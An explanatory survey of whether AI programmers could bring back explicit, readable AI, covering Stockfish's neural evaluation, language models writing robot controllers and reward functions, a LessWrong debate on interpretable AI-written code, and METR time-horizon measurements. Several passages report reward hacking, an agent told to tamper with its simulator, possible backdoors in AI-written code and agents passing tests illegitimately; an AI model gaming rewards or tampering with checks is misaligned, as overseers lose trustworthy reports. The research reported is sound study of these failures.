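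Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543 of 60,000 fast games against the version with the hand-written evaluation. It scored 63% of the points, a lead of 93 Elo. In 40,000 longer games, its lead was 89 Elo. The network version was stronger even though it searched about half as fast, according to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, came out that September, and Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* puts it about 130 Elo points above Stockfish 11.

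A shortage of labor alone can hardly explain this result. Volunteers had worked on the old evaluation for years, using mass testing to find which changes helped, yet one of the first networks in the engine beat it. A defender of the labor explanation could answer that more work went into the network, because training adjusts far more numbers than volunteers ever could.

The developers kept the old evaluation in the program for three years, partly in the hope that it would suggest useful inputs for the network or improvements to the search. They deleted it in July 2023. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation that this idea "did not materialize". The old evaluation made up about a quarter of the code, and removing it lowered the engine's rating by about two Elo points in three tests of 100,000 games each. By then it added almost nothing to what the network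 had learned, as the knowledge explanation would predict. But the engine still played very slightly better with the old code, so the tests don't support Sutton's stronger claim that built-in knowledge inhibits progress, except in the sense that somebody had to maintain it.

According to Stockfish's documentation, quoted in *SF wiki exploration*, the hand-written evaluation was about 250 points weaker than the network. That gap overstates the disadvantage of hand-written knowledge, because the developers stopped updating the hand-written evaluation in 2020 but kept improving the network.

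Removing Stockfish's classical evaluation also had a drawback that Elo doesn't measure. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, one user complained that players could understand the old evaluation's dozen or so factors and switch them on or off, whereas the network was a black box.

### The explicit code that survived

Stockfish still has an explicit search, which its developers refine by hand. Stockfish 16 won the main engine tournaments of its time, usually against Leela Chess Zero, an engine built around a larger neural network. Learning replaced the code that judged positions, but people kept writing the code that decides which positions to judge, so "learning beat code" is a poor summary of chess. This doesn't contradict Sutton, who counts search among the general methods that make use of computation.

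Some human knowledge has come back. In November 2025 the developers gave the network new inputs that record which pieces attack which others. Any beginner knows that this matters, but working out how to use it took volunteers more than half a year and over 11,000 messages, according to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20251112-0949* (2025), and one test put the gain at about 14 points. The inputs appeared in Stockfish 18 in January 2026. Stockfish 19 dropped some of them as redundant and added inputs for pairs of pawns. People now choose some of the network's inputs, and training sets the weight of each. That fits a narrower version of the knowledge explanation, in which experts know many of the right concepts but are bad at weighing them against each other.

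### What cheap labor should change

If the labor explanation is right, hand-written evaluation should recover much of the ground it lost to the network, and the gap should shrink as the effort grows. Coding agents could write and test thousands of new terms, continuing long after volunteers would have lost interest. Outside chess, explicit systems should return first where the experts' knowledge was sound but upkeep was the problem, as with Digital's rules for configuring computers.

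If the knowledge explanation is right, agents that write down what chess books say should stop improving at about the level human programmers reached. Cheap labor would still help with search code, testing and the choice of inputs, and in fields where the rules are already fully known, such as tax. But to judge positions better than a trained network, an agent would have to discover something people don't know by running experiments and learning from the results, which would take computation as well as labor.

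An early attempt to improve Stockfish with language models shows how much computation testing can take. In July 2025, Matovic doubted in *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* that language models could contribute to the engine, and the programmer Jost Triller replied that he was already trying. The models had proposed roughly 500 changes, of which three had passed the short test. In August, one passed the long test after 321,012 games. It won 82,891 and lost 81,995, a gain of about one Elo point. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Stockfish is among the hardest programs to improve, so the low success rate is weak evidence of what agents can do now. But changes from better models would still need testing, because detecting a one-point improvement takes a huge number of games.

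## Language models that write robot controllers and reward functions, since 2022

The language models that proposed changes to Stockfish were editing a program that people had worked on for years, but in robotics, researchers have had language models write programs from scratch since 2022. Sometimes the program is the controller, which reads the sensors and moves the arm. In other systems the program is only the reward function, and reinforcement learning trains a network to score well on it and control the robot. A person can read the program in both cases, but a reward function shows only what the network was trained to achieve, and the robot's behavior is still hidden in the network's weights.

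### Programs that move the robot

Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, showed a language model a few instructions, each followed by Python code that carries it out, and then gave it a new instruction. The model answered with new code, which ran directly on the robot. Suppose the instruction is to move a red block to the right, 5 centimeters at a time, until it is level with a blue bowl. The program would look roughly like this:

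```
while find("red block").x < find("blue bowl").x:
    spot = find("red block") + (0.05, 0)
    pick_and_place("red block", spot)
```

Here `find` is a perception call, which runs a trained network on the camera image and returns an object's position in meters. `pick_and_place` is a motion primitive, a ready-made routine that grips an object and sets it down somewhere else. The language model writes only the loop and the arithmetic that connect the two.

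Liang and colleagues compared such programs in simulation with a network trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On familiar geometric tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, the network succeeded 97% of the time and the programs 89%. On new instructions with unfamiliar details, the network's success rate fell to almost zero, while the programs succeeded 62% of the time.

The programs could do only what the perception calls and primitives allowed, and they could not handle an instruction like "build a house with the blocks". Before running a program, the system checked it for import statements and a few other risky commands, which protects the computer but not a person standing next to the arm.

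*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 play the building game Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 proposed a task, wrote a program for it, ran the program and revised it over up to four rounds. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether the task was done. If it was, Voyager stored the program in a library with a short description. For each later task, Voyager fetched the five programs whose descriptions fit best, and GPT-4 could call them in its new code.

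The library made little difference for wooden and stone tools, but it seems to have helped with harder tasks. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none without it. In a fresh Minecraft world, it needed about 19 rounds of prompting for each of four new tasks, compared with about 30 without the library. These results come from only three runs per test.

Both systems relied on language models that are now several generations old, and on commands that people had written in advance. Later systems have built on the same idea. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists one that writes robot programs from videos and another that coordinates a group of robots.

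### Coding agents as robot programmers in 2026

A robot fetching a can from a crowded shelf must decide which objects to move and in what order. It must also find arm movements that don't hit anything. The two problems depend on each other, because moving one object changes which others the arm can reach. Roboticists call the combined problem task and motion planning. They usually solve it with a planner, a program that searches for a workable sequence of actions. For each new kind of problem, engineers must describe the available actions, state when each one applies, and write code that generates possible grasps and positions.

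Merler, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, tested whether coding agents could do without that engineering. Each agent got a task description and a simulator to experiment in, but not the simulator's source code, any planning tools or internet access. It had $20 of model use to write one program that would work for any arrangement of the objects. The researchers then froze the program and ran it, without a language model, on 100 new arrangements. They did this five times for each agent in each of 28 simulated environments.

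Engineers had already built planners for 16 of the environments, which solved 47% of the test cases. GPT-6 Astra's programs solved 95%, Claude Opus 5's solved 82% and GPT-5.6 Sol's solved 56%. The agents' programs also needed much less computation. Across 14 of the environments, Astra's took half a second per case and Opus's took about two seconds, while the planners took 29 seconds.

This comparison shows that agents can now replace a good deal of skilled robotics engineering, at least in simulation. Part of their advantage comes from specialization, because an agent's program can exploit whatever all the cases in one environment have in common, while a planner works out each case from scratch. The comparison can't show whether code beats trained networks, since both sides are explicit code.

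These agents got much of their knowledge by experiment, whereas the builders of expert systems had to get theirs from specialists. In one environment, Opus wrote down a geometric model of the robot's arm from memory. The simulator didn't report where the hand was, so Opus had the hand hold a cube and recorded where the cube went as the joints moved. Fitting six numbers to these observations cut the model's typical error from 38.9 millimeters to 1.8.

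The agents did worst on tasks where many small objects move at once. Astra's programs averaged 14% at scooping and pouring in three dimensions and 3% at a simple sweeping task, and the other agents did worse. In a task that called for sweeping cubes into a drawer, Astra's best program solved every case by picking the cubes up instead. The one Astra program that did sweep solved 15% of cases. Results also sometimes varied widely between runs. On one shelf-stacking task, some of Opus's programs solved every case and others solved none.

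Some programs failed because the agent misunderstood the goal. In one task the robot had to sort cubes into bins, and the agents had to infer from rewards and images which bin each cube belonged in. Astra's programs assigned cubes to bins by their order in the simulator's list. That rule worked with four cubes but failed every time with twenty, the kind of brittleness McCarthy complained about. When Astra could read the simulator's source code, which states the correct bin for each cube, its success rate on this task rose from 43% to 95%.

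All the programs received the exact position of every object, which a real robot has to work out from its cameras. Another survey, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), calls the link to the physical world the central bottleneck for code that controls robots. Code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and depend on contact, calibration and chance.

The kind of command matters too. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, compared programs written by Gemini 3 Pro with networks trained by reinforcement learning. On four robot-arm tasks, where each action moves the hand a certain distance, the programs needed less practice than the networks in every task and ended up better in one. On six simulated bodies, where each action sets the turning force at every joint, the networks did better overall. In both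 groups the model wrote proportional controllers, which push harder the further the robot is from its target:

push = *k* × (target − current position)

The model then tuned *k* from one attempt to the next. A rule like this works well for moving a hand toward a cup but is less suited to running, where the right force at each of many joints depends on what the others are doing.

### Programs that score the robot

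Few people could write down the force that each joint of a running robot should apply from moment to moment. It is much easier to describe good running as keeping the right speed, staying upright and moving smoothly. Researchers can therefore have a language model write that description as a reward function, then use it to train a network that controls the joints.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) automated the writing and testing of reward functions. It gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can sense and do, and GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions. Eureka then trains a network on each candidate that runs without errors and evaluates the network using a separate task score, such as the share of successful attempts.

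Next, Eureka sends GPT-4 a report on the reward function that led to the best score, showing how the task score and each part of the reward changed during training. If one part hardly changed, for example, the network could not improve it as written, and GPT-4 should rescale or replace it. GPT-4 then writes 16 new versions, and the cycle repeats. For each task, Ma and colleagues did five runs of five rounds each, for a total of 400 reward functions.

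One of their examples is for a robot hand that has to turn an object to a given orientation:

reward = 0.5 × orientation + 0.3 × closeness − 0.2 × spin penalty

The first term grows as the object nears the target orientation, and the second grows as the nearest fingertip gets closer to the object. The third is meant to discourage spinning the object too fast.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with 10 kinds of robot, including four-legged robots, a drone and pairs of humanlike hands. They compared its reward functions with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Eureka's did at least as well on 24 of the tasks, and the average improvement was 52%. A simulated hand trained in two stages with a Eureka reward function also learned to spin a pen between its fingers, which no earlier system had managed.

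The comparison favors Eureka in one way, because Eureka selected its best rewards from hundreds of candidates using the same task score on which it was compared with the experts. But the training settings suited the experts' rewards. The detailed reports seem to have been important, since results on a group of nine tasks fell by 29% when GPT-4 was given only the task score.

Eureka also did better when it started from a human reward function, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them into a reward. Deep Blue's chess experts also had trouble combining the quantities they knew were important.

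### From the simulator to a real robot

A robot dog trained with Eureka's reward could not walk at all in the real world. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) explain in *DrEureka* that a network can often get a higher score in simulation by overworking the motors or moving in unnatural ways. Eureka selects the reward functions that lead to the highest scores, so it tends to drop the terms that would prevent this behavior.

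The first of DrEureka's two changes was to tell GPT-4 that the robot should keep its body steady and move its legs smoothly, within the limits of its joints. GPT-4 then wrote a reward function that multiplies five terms, for speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. Because the terms are multiplied, a robot that runs at exactly the right speed but pushes a joint past its limit gets no reward. If they were added, the robot's speed could make up for exceeding the joint limit.

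Second, the network trained in many slightly different simulated worlds so that it would not depend on the details of any one. To set this up, DrEureka varied friction, gravity, motor strength and other quantities one at a time to find the range of each in which an initial network still worked. GPT-4 then chose which quantities to vary during training, and by how much.

On a 5-meter track, the robot walked at 1.83 meters per second with the best of 16 networks trained using DrEureka, and at 1.66 with the average one. It walked at 1.32 with a network trained using a human-designed reward and setup. A robot hand turned a cube nearly three times as far in 20 seconds as it did with the human design, although it dropped the cube sooner with the average DrEureka network. A robot dog learned to balance on a yoga ball, a task for which nobody had designed a reward before. It stayed on for an average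 of 15 seconds in the lab, with a loose strap to catch it.

Even without the varied practice worlds, the robot dog walked at 1.21 meters per second with DrEureka's reward function, compared with zero for Eureka's. Badly chosen worlds were risky. When GPT-4 picked the ranges for them without the preliminary tests, 15 of the 16 networks made the robot move jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cutoff that protects its motors.

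### When the reward is wrong

*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) reports that the average machine-written reward function fails, so finding a good one takes many attempts. Some failures are easy to notice because the code crashes or the network learns nothing. It is a bigger problem when the network can collect the reward without doing the task.

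In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a simple grid world to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Agents succeed at this task too rarely to learn from success alone, so the researchers asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to add smaller rewards along the way. One of its reward functions gave 0.02 points for every step forward, so a hundred steps earned 2 points even if the agent never touched the key. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned a high total reward, but it completed the task about 5% of the time.

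There is a standard way to rule out this kind of exploit. Suppose a function Φ rates how promising each situation is. The bonus for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ is then

*γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where *γ* is the same number that makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 1, the bonuses around any circle add up to zero, because the agent loses by walking away from the key exactly what it gained by approaching it. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that bonuses of this form don't change which policy is best. The language model's reward functions did not follow this form, so they came with no such guarantee.

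Wang and colleagues found two other kinds of fault. The model sometimes made errors in using the simulator's interface, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for each action, but these disappeared once the instructions described the interface in full. Occasionally the added rewards were too small to have any effect.

To catch exploits like walking in circles, the researchers compared reward with success after a short training run. If the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%, the system warned the language model that the agent might be collecting reward without completing the task, and asked it to revise the reward function. With up to three revisions, success on the key-and-door task rose from 58% to 98%. On a harder task with a corridor, it rose from 31% to 87%, compared with 29% for a reward function written by a person.

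It is less clear that the warnings themselves caused the improvement. Telling the model about the common faults in advance, without specific warnings, achieved 88% and 71% on the two tasks. The check also raised false alarms, because a network that is learning properly may still have a low success rate early on. In a small test on the corridor task, switching off the check for exploits raised success from 71% to 100%.

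Some faults are visible to anyone who reads the code. In Eureka's reward for turning an object, the spin penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5, and above that it is

exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5))

The penalty is close to 1 at speeds just above 0.5, but it falls to 0.08 at a speed of 1 and below 0.001 at a speed of 2. So the hand loses less reward for spinning the object very fast than for spinning it a little too fast, which is the opposite of what the penalty is for. The paper prints this formula as an example of how Eureka improves its rewards. Automatic testing would not catch such a mistake as long as the task score still went up.

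Comparing reward with success has a similar weakness, because it works only if the measure of success captures what people want. Eureka's robot dog would have passed this check because it did well on both measures in simulation, and the problem appeared only in a trial on the real robot. People watching a simulation can catch some of these cases. In another Eureka experiment, GPT-4 revised the reward for a running humanoid based on a person's written comments. The resulting humanoid ran a bit slower than the version with the best task score, but it was more stable, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

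Giving the language model several measures of performance can also help. Gallego (2026) found this in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, using programs that control a team in a simulated game. The team picks apples, which grow only if some members clean a river. Having too few cleaners can produce the same total reward as having too many, so the language model can't work out from the total which way to change its program. It can distinguish the two cases using separate measures of how evenly the team shared the reward and how long the apples lasted. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received these measures along with the total, its programs earned 54% more reward.

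But extra measures don't help if a program can tamper with the simulator that produces them. When Gallego told Claude Opus 4.6 to tamper with the simulator, it found five ways to do it. These attacks raised the reward by as much as 59 times, and the other measures improved too. As one defense, Merler and colleagues ran their simulator on a server outside the agents' sandbox, and tested the barrier by trying to get through it themselves.

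## The debate since 2023 over whether AI programmers could build explicit AI

Each robot program in those experiments did one kind of task, and researchers could measure how well it did. *Using (Uninterpretable) LLMs to Generate Interpretable AI Code* (Skalse, 2023), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, considers having language models write whole AI systems as readable code, including systems whose answers nobody can easily check.

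### A program between the network and the answer

People can trust some answers without trusting whoever produced them. A mathematician can check a proof line by line, even if its author is dishonest. But to know that a chess move is good, one must either trust the player or be good at chess. Skalse points out that much of what people want from AI is more like judging a chess move. If they can't check the answer, they have to trust the network, either because they have studied its internals or because they trust how it was trained.

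Skalse's alternative is to put a readable program in between:

training → neural network → readable program → answer

People would check the program once. After that they could rely on its answers, even if they didn't trust the network that wrote it.

The post's main example is a medical AI that nobody should be able to talk into recommending homeopathy. Training a language model to refuse, and having testers try to trick it, makes such a recommendation unlikely, but testers can't try every possible question. Skalse suggested having the model write an expert system instead, and thought GPT-4 could already write a decent one with a little direction. If that system could only recommend treatments from a list of 400, none of them homeopathic, no question could make it recommend homeopathy, and a reader could confirm this by going through the list.

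This is a real advantage, but only for requirements that someone can state exactly. MYCIN's recommendation of tetracycline would have passed the same check, because tetracycline is a good drug, and McCarthy's cholera patient would still have died. A proof comes with a statement of what it proves, but nobody has written down exactly what makes medical advice good.

One commenter asked how anyone could safely use an unreadable AI to write the program in the first place. Skalse replied that its safety wouldn't matter if people could check its output well enough, but conceded that in practice the AI must be willing to write code without backdoors that its reviewers would miss. Skalse expected this to be easier than making an independent agent safe, because writing software is a limited task that doesn't require lasting goals. (Skalse has since co-written a paper on AI with quantitative safety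 guarantees, listed in *Joar Max Viktor Skalse*, a profile page at the research organization FAR.AI.)

### If no readable program exists

Skalse doesn't know whether a readable program could do a chief executive's job, but argues that if no readable program can do a task, no one can fully interpret a network that does it. Fully interpreting a network means working out what it computes and how, and anyone who had done that could write the result down as a readable program.

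The inference is valid as long as "readable" means the same thing in both halves. But it is only about whether a program exists, and people may be unable to find it even if it does. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, yet people recorded the movements of the planets for many centuries before Newton wrote it down. Skalse grants in the replies that a suitable program might be too hard to find, even with powerful AI.

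A program can also be too large to understand. A neural network is itself a kind of program. The 2013 Atari network would fill about 13,600 pages if printed with one weight per line and 50 lines per page. Each line would be simple, such as "multiply this input by 0.013 and add it to the total", but nobody would understand the whole. Whether a task has a readable program therefore depends on how much people are willing to read. Skalse is also unsure how to formalize the claim that a task has no readable program.

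The dilemma also doesn't address partial understanding. Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent's paddle and found that their Pong networks depended on it, without having to interpret the weights. Partial knowledge of a working network can be very useful, while half of a medical program may be useless. The dilemma does establish that readable programs are no more hopeless in principle than complete interpretation of networks, but it doesn't show that such programs are practical.

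A commenter on Skalse's post offered a better argument for writing new programs. Suppose the goal is a chess program that people understand and that plays about as well as a given network. People could reach it by explaining the network, or by writing a different program and explaining that one. Having the second option can't make the goal harder to reach, and it makes the goal easier to reach if some other program is simpler to explain, which depends on the task.

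### A thousand years of work in a weekend

One of the objectors in the thread was Beren Millidge, who had published *Why GOFAI failed* (Millidge, 2023) that April. GOFAI stands for "good old-fashioned AI", the usual nickname for AI built from hand-written rules and symbols. The essay attributes GOFAI's failure to the amount of human labor it required, including collecting facts for Cyc and designing features for older vision programs.

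Millidge doubted that the proposal would work for AI with general intelligence, even though cheap AI labor ought to solve the problem if expensive labor was the cause. A model would have no examples of such a program to learn from, so only a model that already had general intelligence could write one. Millidge also thought that a readable version would be much harder to build than a trained one. Every known example of intelligence, whether a brain or a network, is a large mass of connections shaped by optimization, and its workings may be too detailed for anyone to understand except in outline.

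Skalse agreed that a very capable model would be needed but said the goal was a system people could trust, even if an untrusted one had to come first. On the point about detail, Skalse returned to the dilemma that if intelligence is that messy, full interpretation of networks will fail too. That may be true, but it doesn't make the readable program easier to write. A better answer is that many useful jobs, such as the computer configuration that XCON did for years, don't need general intelligence.

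Another commenter asked for a hard task on which an expert system would be more robust than a modest network trained on examples from GPT-4. The commenter doubted that any existed, because interesting tasks are full of edge cases and stacked rules interact in unexpected ways. One task the commenter had in mind was judging whether a text is positive or negative. A rule might count "good" as positive, but then "not good" needs an exception, "not only good but cheap" needs an exception to the exception, and "good luck getting a refund" needs its own rule.

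Skalse had no example to offer, but thought the main problem with hand-built systems was the labor they took, more than how well they worked. Skalse's evidence was Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. By Skalse's account, Watson took a large team of experts four years of intense engineering, while an afternoon spent fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, would probably give similar performance. But a fleet of AI engineers might put 1,000 years of work into such a problem over a weekend.

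At 2,000 working hours a year, that is two million hours, or about 42,000 agents working at human speed for 48 hours without a break. They could hardly all work at once, since much of the work on such a system consists of testing one change before deciding on the next. Watson is also an imperfect example of a hand-built system, because it learned from old quiz questions how much weight to give each kind of evidence. The comparison probably makes GPT-2 look better than it was, since it was bad at recalling facts.

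More labor would only partly solve the problem of edge cases. The agents could write an exception for every odd sentence they found, and the program might then judge text very well. But if that took a million exceptions, nobody could read the program, and readability was the reason for writing one. Skalse is willing to give up some performance for transparency, provided the loss isn't too large. Later experiments with agent-written programs have begun to address how large the loss would be for a task like this.

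### Mixing readable and unreadable parts

The commenter who argued for writing new programs didn't expect that anyone would ever fully explain the strongest chess networks. At some point, the only explanation would be that a certain feature of a position tends to go with winning. The commenter therefore proposed a weaker version of Skalse's idea that allows some parts of the program to stay unreadable.

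In chess, a network that picks moves directly is the hardest to understand. An explicit search that uses a network to score positions is easier, because a reader can at least follow how the scores lead to a move. A search that scores positions by adding up the values of named features is easier still. Stockfish, which pairs an explicit search with a network, is one of the strongest engines in the world, so the readability gained from explicit search evidently doesn't make an engine weaker.

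The commenter imagined going further by having language models write 1,000 short functions, each of which detects one feature of a position, such as whether White still has both bishops or whether three pawns stand in front of White's king. The scoring network would take these features as inputs, so it could presumably be smaller for the same playing strength, which would leave less of it to interpret. The commenter didn't know how much smaller. Stockfish's newer inputs, which record the attacks between pieces, resemble this proposal, but the reported benefit was a stronger engine, not a more readable one.

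Skalse agreed that competitive systems would probably need some unreadable parts, at least in some fields, but didn't think rules that only work on average were a problem. For example, "When solving a maze, start from the end" is understandable advice even to someone who can't say why it works. The commenter largely agreed, and suggested that for safety it might be enough to see that a rule isn't doing anything harmful.

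How much a mixed program helps depends on what the unreadable part controls. A chess network produces only a single number for each position, but nearly all of the engine's play depends on those numbers. If the network overrated positions in which the engine had lost its queen, even a flawless search would choose moves that lose the queen, and reading the search code would not reveal the fault.

### Patel's question to Sutton

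In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a similar idea with Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. Patel read the essay as saying that careful hand-tuning by researchers works but scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed with that reading. Patel then asked whether it might make sense to go back to building AI by hand after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. He reasoned that doubling the world's computing power doesn't increase the number of human researchers, but can turn a million AI researchers into two million, so labor would grow as fast as computation.

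Sutton first said that once there is AGI, "we're done". When Patel explained that the researchers would be trying to surpass their own abilities, Sutton answered that if they weren't already superhuman, the knowledge they put in wouldn't be either. He pointed to AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that improved by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. He then played down the lesson itself, calling it an observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

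Sutton thus accepted the labor explanation for the past but relied on the knowledge explanation for the future. His reply is strong against AI researchers that write down what they have read, but weaker against ones that experiment. When Claude Opus 5 corrected its model of a robot's arm by experiment, it also learned from experience, and it stored what it learned as code.

Patel doesn't seem to have expected hand-built AI to return either. In a follow-up episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast the next month, he said that the systems AGI goes on to build would "almost certainly be based on Richard's vision".

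### Counting palm trees

A former robotics developer discussed the question at greater length on LessWrong, arguing that hand-built AI was hopeless but expressing uncertainty about whether this would still be true with enormous numbers of superintelligent programmers. A computer receives images and sounds as huge arrays of numbers, and it should output probabilities because the evidence rarely settles a question. The developer argued that whatever turns one into the other will inevitably be another huge array of numbers that nobody can read, and challenged anyone who disagreed to write a function that counts the palm trees in a 4K photograph.

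Such a photograph has 3,840 × 2,160 pixels with three color values each, or nearly 25 million numbers. A programmer might start with a rule that looks for a green tuft on top of a thin brown column. That rule would miss a palm that looks black at sunset, or one seen from above with its trunk hidden, and it would wrongly count a palm printed on a shirt. Every correction would need further corrections, whereas a trained network can weigh thousands of weak clues at once.

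But palm trees are hard to recognize because nobody can define one in terms of pixels, not because the array is large. A few lines of code can average 25 million numbers, and Weng's Breakout program found the ball on the screen by its color. Probabilities don't require a network either, since MYCIN combined uncertain evidence with a one-line formula. The argument from perception is convincing for things that people can recognize but not define. That covers much of seeing and hearing, but much less of the work that follows, such as planning a route or working out a dose.

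A mixed program can use a trained network to find the trees and ordinary code to count them, as *Code as Policies* did with blocks and bowls. But the network's mistakes carry through to the count. If the network finds each tree 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will find all ten trees in a photograph only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Even provably correct counting code would then give the wrong total for about four in ten such photographs.

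The developer guessed that an army of superintelligent programmers could, at enormous cost, hand-build a chatbot that another superintelligence could understand. But an opponent who kept inventing situations outside the builders' experience would defeat it. Trained systems can be brittle too, as the game-playing networks were when researchers made their games easier. Hand-built systems are at a special disadvantage only if learning handles unforeseen cases better than rules do, as it often but not always has.

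Another participant thought that fuzzy categories were not enough to make the skeptics' case, because some mathematics can handle fuzziness. On this view, the skeptics need to say which property of a trained network makes it impossible to understand and improve by hand. One candidate is that each mechanism may take part in so many behaviors that nobody could change it without breaking something else, which would be a much more serious obstacle than a large array.

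### Where an explicit law needs less data

The main reply to the developer was about data. Networks usually need many examples, and in some settings there are few. A robot learning a new job in someone's kitchen can't be allowed to break 10,000 plates. The participant who replied thought that explicit programs written by AI might do surprisingly well in such settings, because a handful of cases can be enough to confirm a good rule. For example, programming in Newton's laws would be much better than training a network on 10,000 observations of the planets.

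A simple consequence of those laws shows why. If *T* is the time a planet takes to go around the Sun, in years, and *a* is its average distance from the Sun, as a multiple of the Earth's, then

*T*² = *a*³

Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so Kepler's third law predicts that its year lasts 1.88 Earth years. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far, so its predicted year is 11.9 Earth years. Both predictions are correct, and the formula needed no training examples. A network trained only on Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars would have little basis for predicting Jupiter's year, because Jupiter is more than three times as far from the Sun as Mars.

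The formula seems to need no data because astronomers had already spent centuries collecting it. A language model benefits from that work by reading. The reply is therefore strongest where people already know the form of the law and only a few numbers are missing, as with the six numbers that Opus fitted to its robot arm. Nobody has a comparable law for what palm trees look like. Someone else in the discussion noted that explicit methods had stayed in use in compilers, file compression and industrial control. Problems in those fields usually come with an exact description.

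Robotics has some of both. The developer remembered watching doctoral students struggle for years with things that seemed basic, and said that even the simplest workable methods for handling objects in clutter soon required a lot of algebra and calculus. The results of Merler and colleagues partly support each side, since the agents' programs did far better at tasks that depend mostly on geometry than at scooping and pouring. But those programs were given the location of every object, so the palm-tree problem didn't arise.

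Another objection is that even if AI programmers could build explicit AI, they might have little reason to. One participant argued that if there were enough AI labor to hand-build a general intelligence, the same labor would advance trained networks even further. Another pointed out that a machine learning researcher paid $1 million a year costs about as much as 30 H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI companies used at the time. If an equally capable AI researcher ran on far fewer chips, it would be worth using AI labor to find savings in computation that had never justified a person's time. This participant therefore expected machine learning to become more labor-intensive, with many more finicky special cases. Skilled hand engineering would then return inside trained networks, where it would do little to make them easier to understand.

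## What engineering labor costs when AI systems supply it

The argument about a researcher's pay and the price of 30 chips assumed that an AI researcher would be as good as a human one. Measurements from 2026 show how close AI systems have come to that level and roughly what their work costs. A company that uses these systems still has to pay people to decide what to build and to check the result.

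### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by how long a task would take a person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The curve has roughly this form:

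chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If *h* is 8 hours and *b* is 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and a 33% chance of completing a 16-hour one.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

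A 27-hour horizon describes how hard a task is, measured by how long people take, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR times are new to each task, so they are slower than an engineer who knows the project. The tasks also come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, which most real work lacks. METR tried some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing a new test for AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the AI-designed tests useful.

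The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Automatic scoring is another source of error, because an agent can sometimes pass a test without doing the task. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours in METR's earlier set, reviewers found at least 16% of apparent successes to be illegitimate.

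### What AI companies report about their own work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents complete, without human intervention, real tasks that OpenAI's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. These tasks are more realistic than METR's, but the researchers choose which ones to delegate, and the mix changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what agents are good at.

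The averages also combine very different results for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Building an explicit AI system is probably more like the complex coding tasks.

An employer may also want an AI system to succeed more than half the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares OpenAI's internal results with extrapolations from METR's benchmark. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks. Part of the gap may arise because researchers sometimes hand over tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that benchmark horizons are a poor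 guide to how much work a company can delegate without checking.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September (covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). It also reported that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures measure authorship and volume, so they are weak evidence of how much of the code was worth writing.

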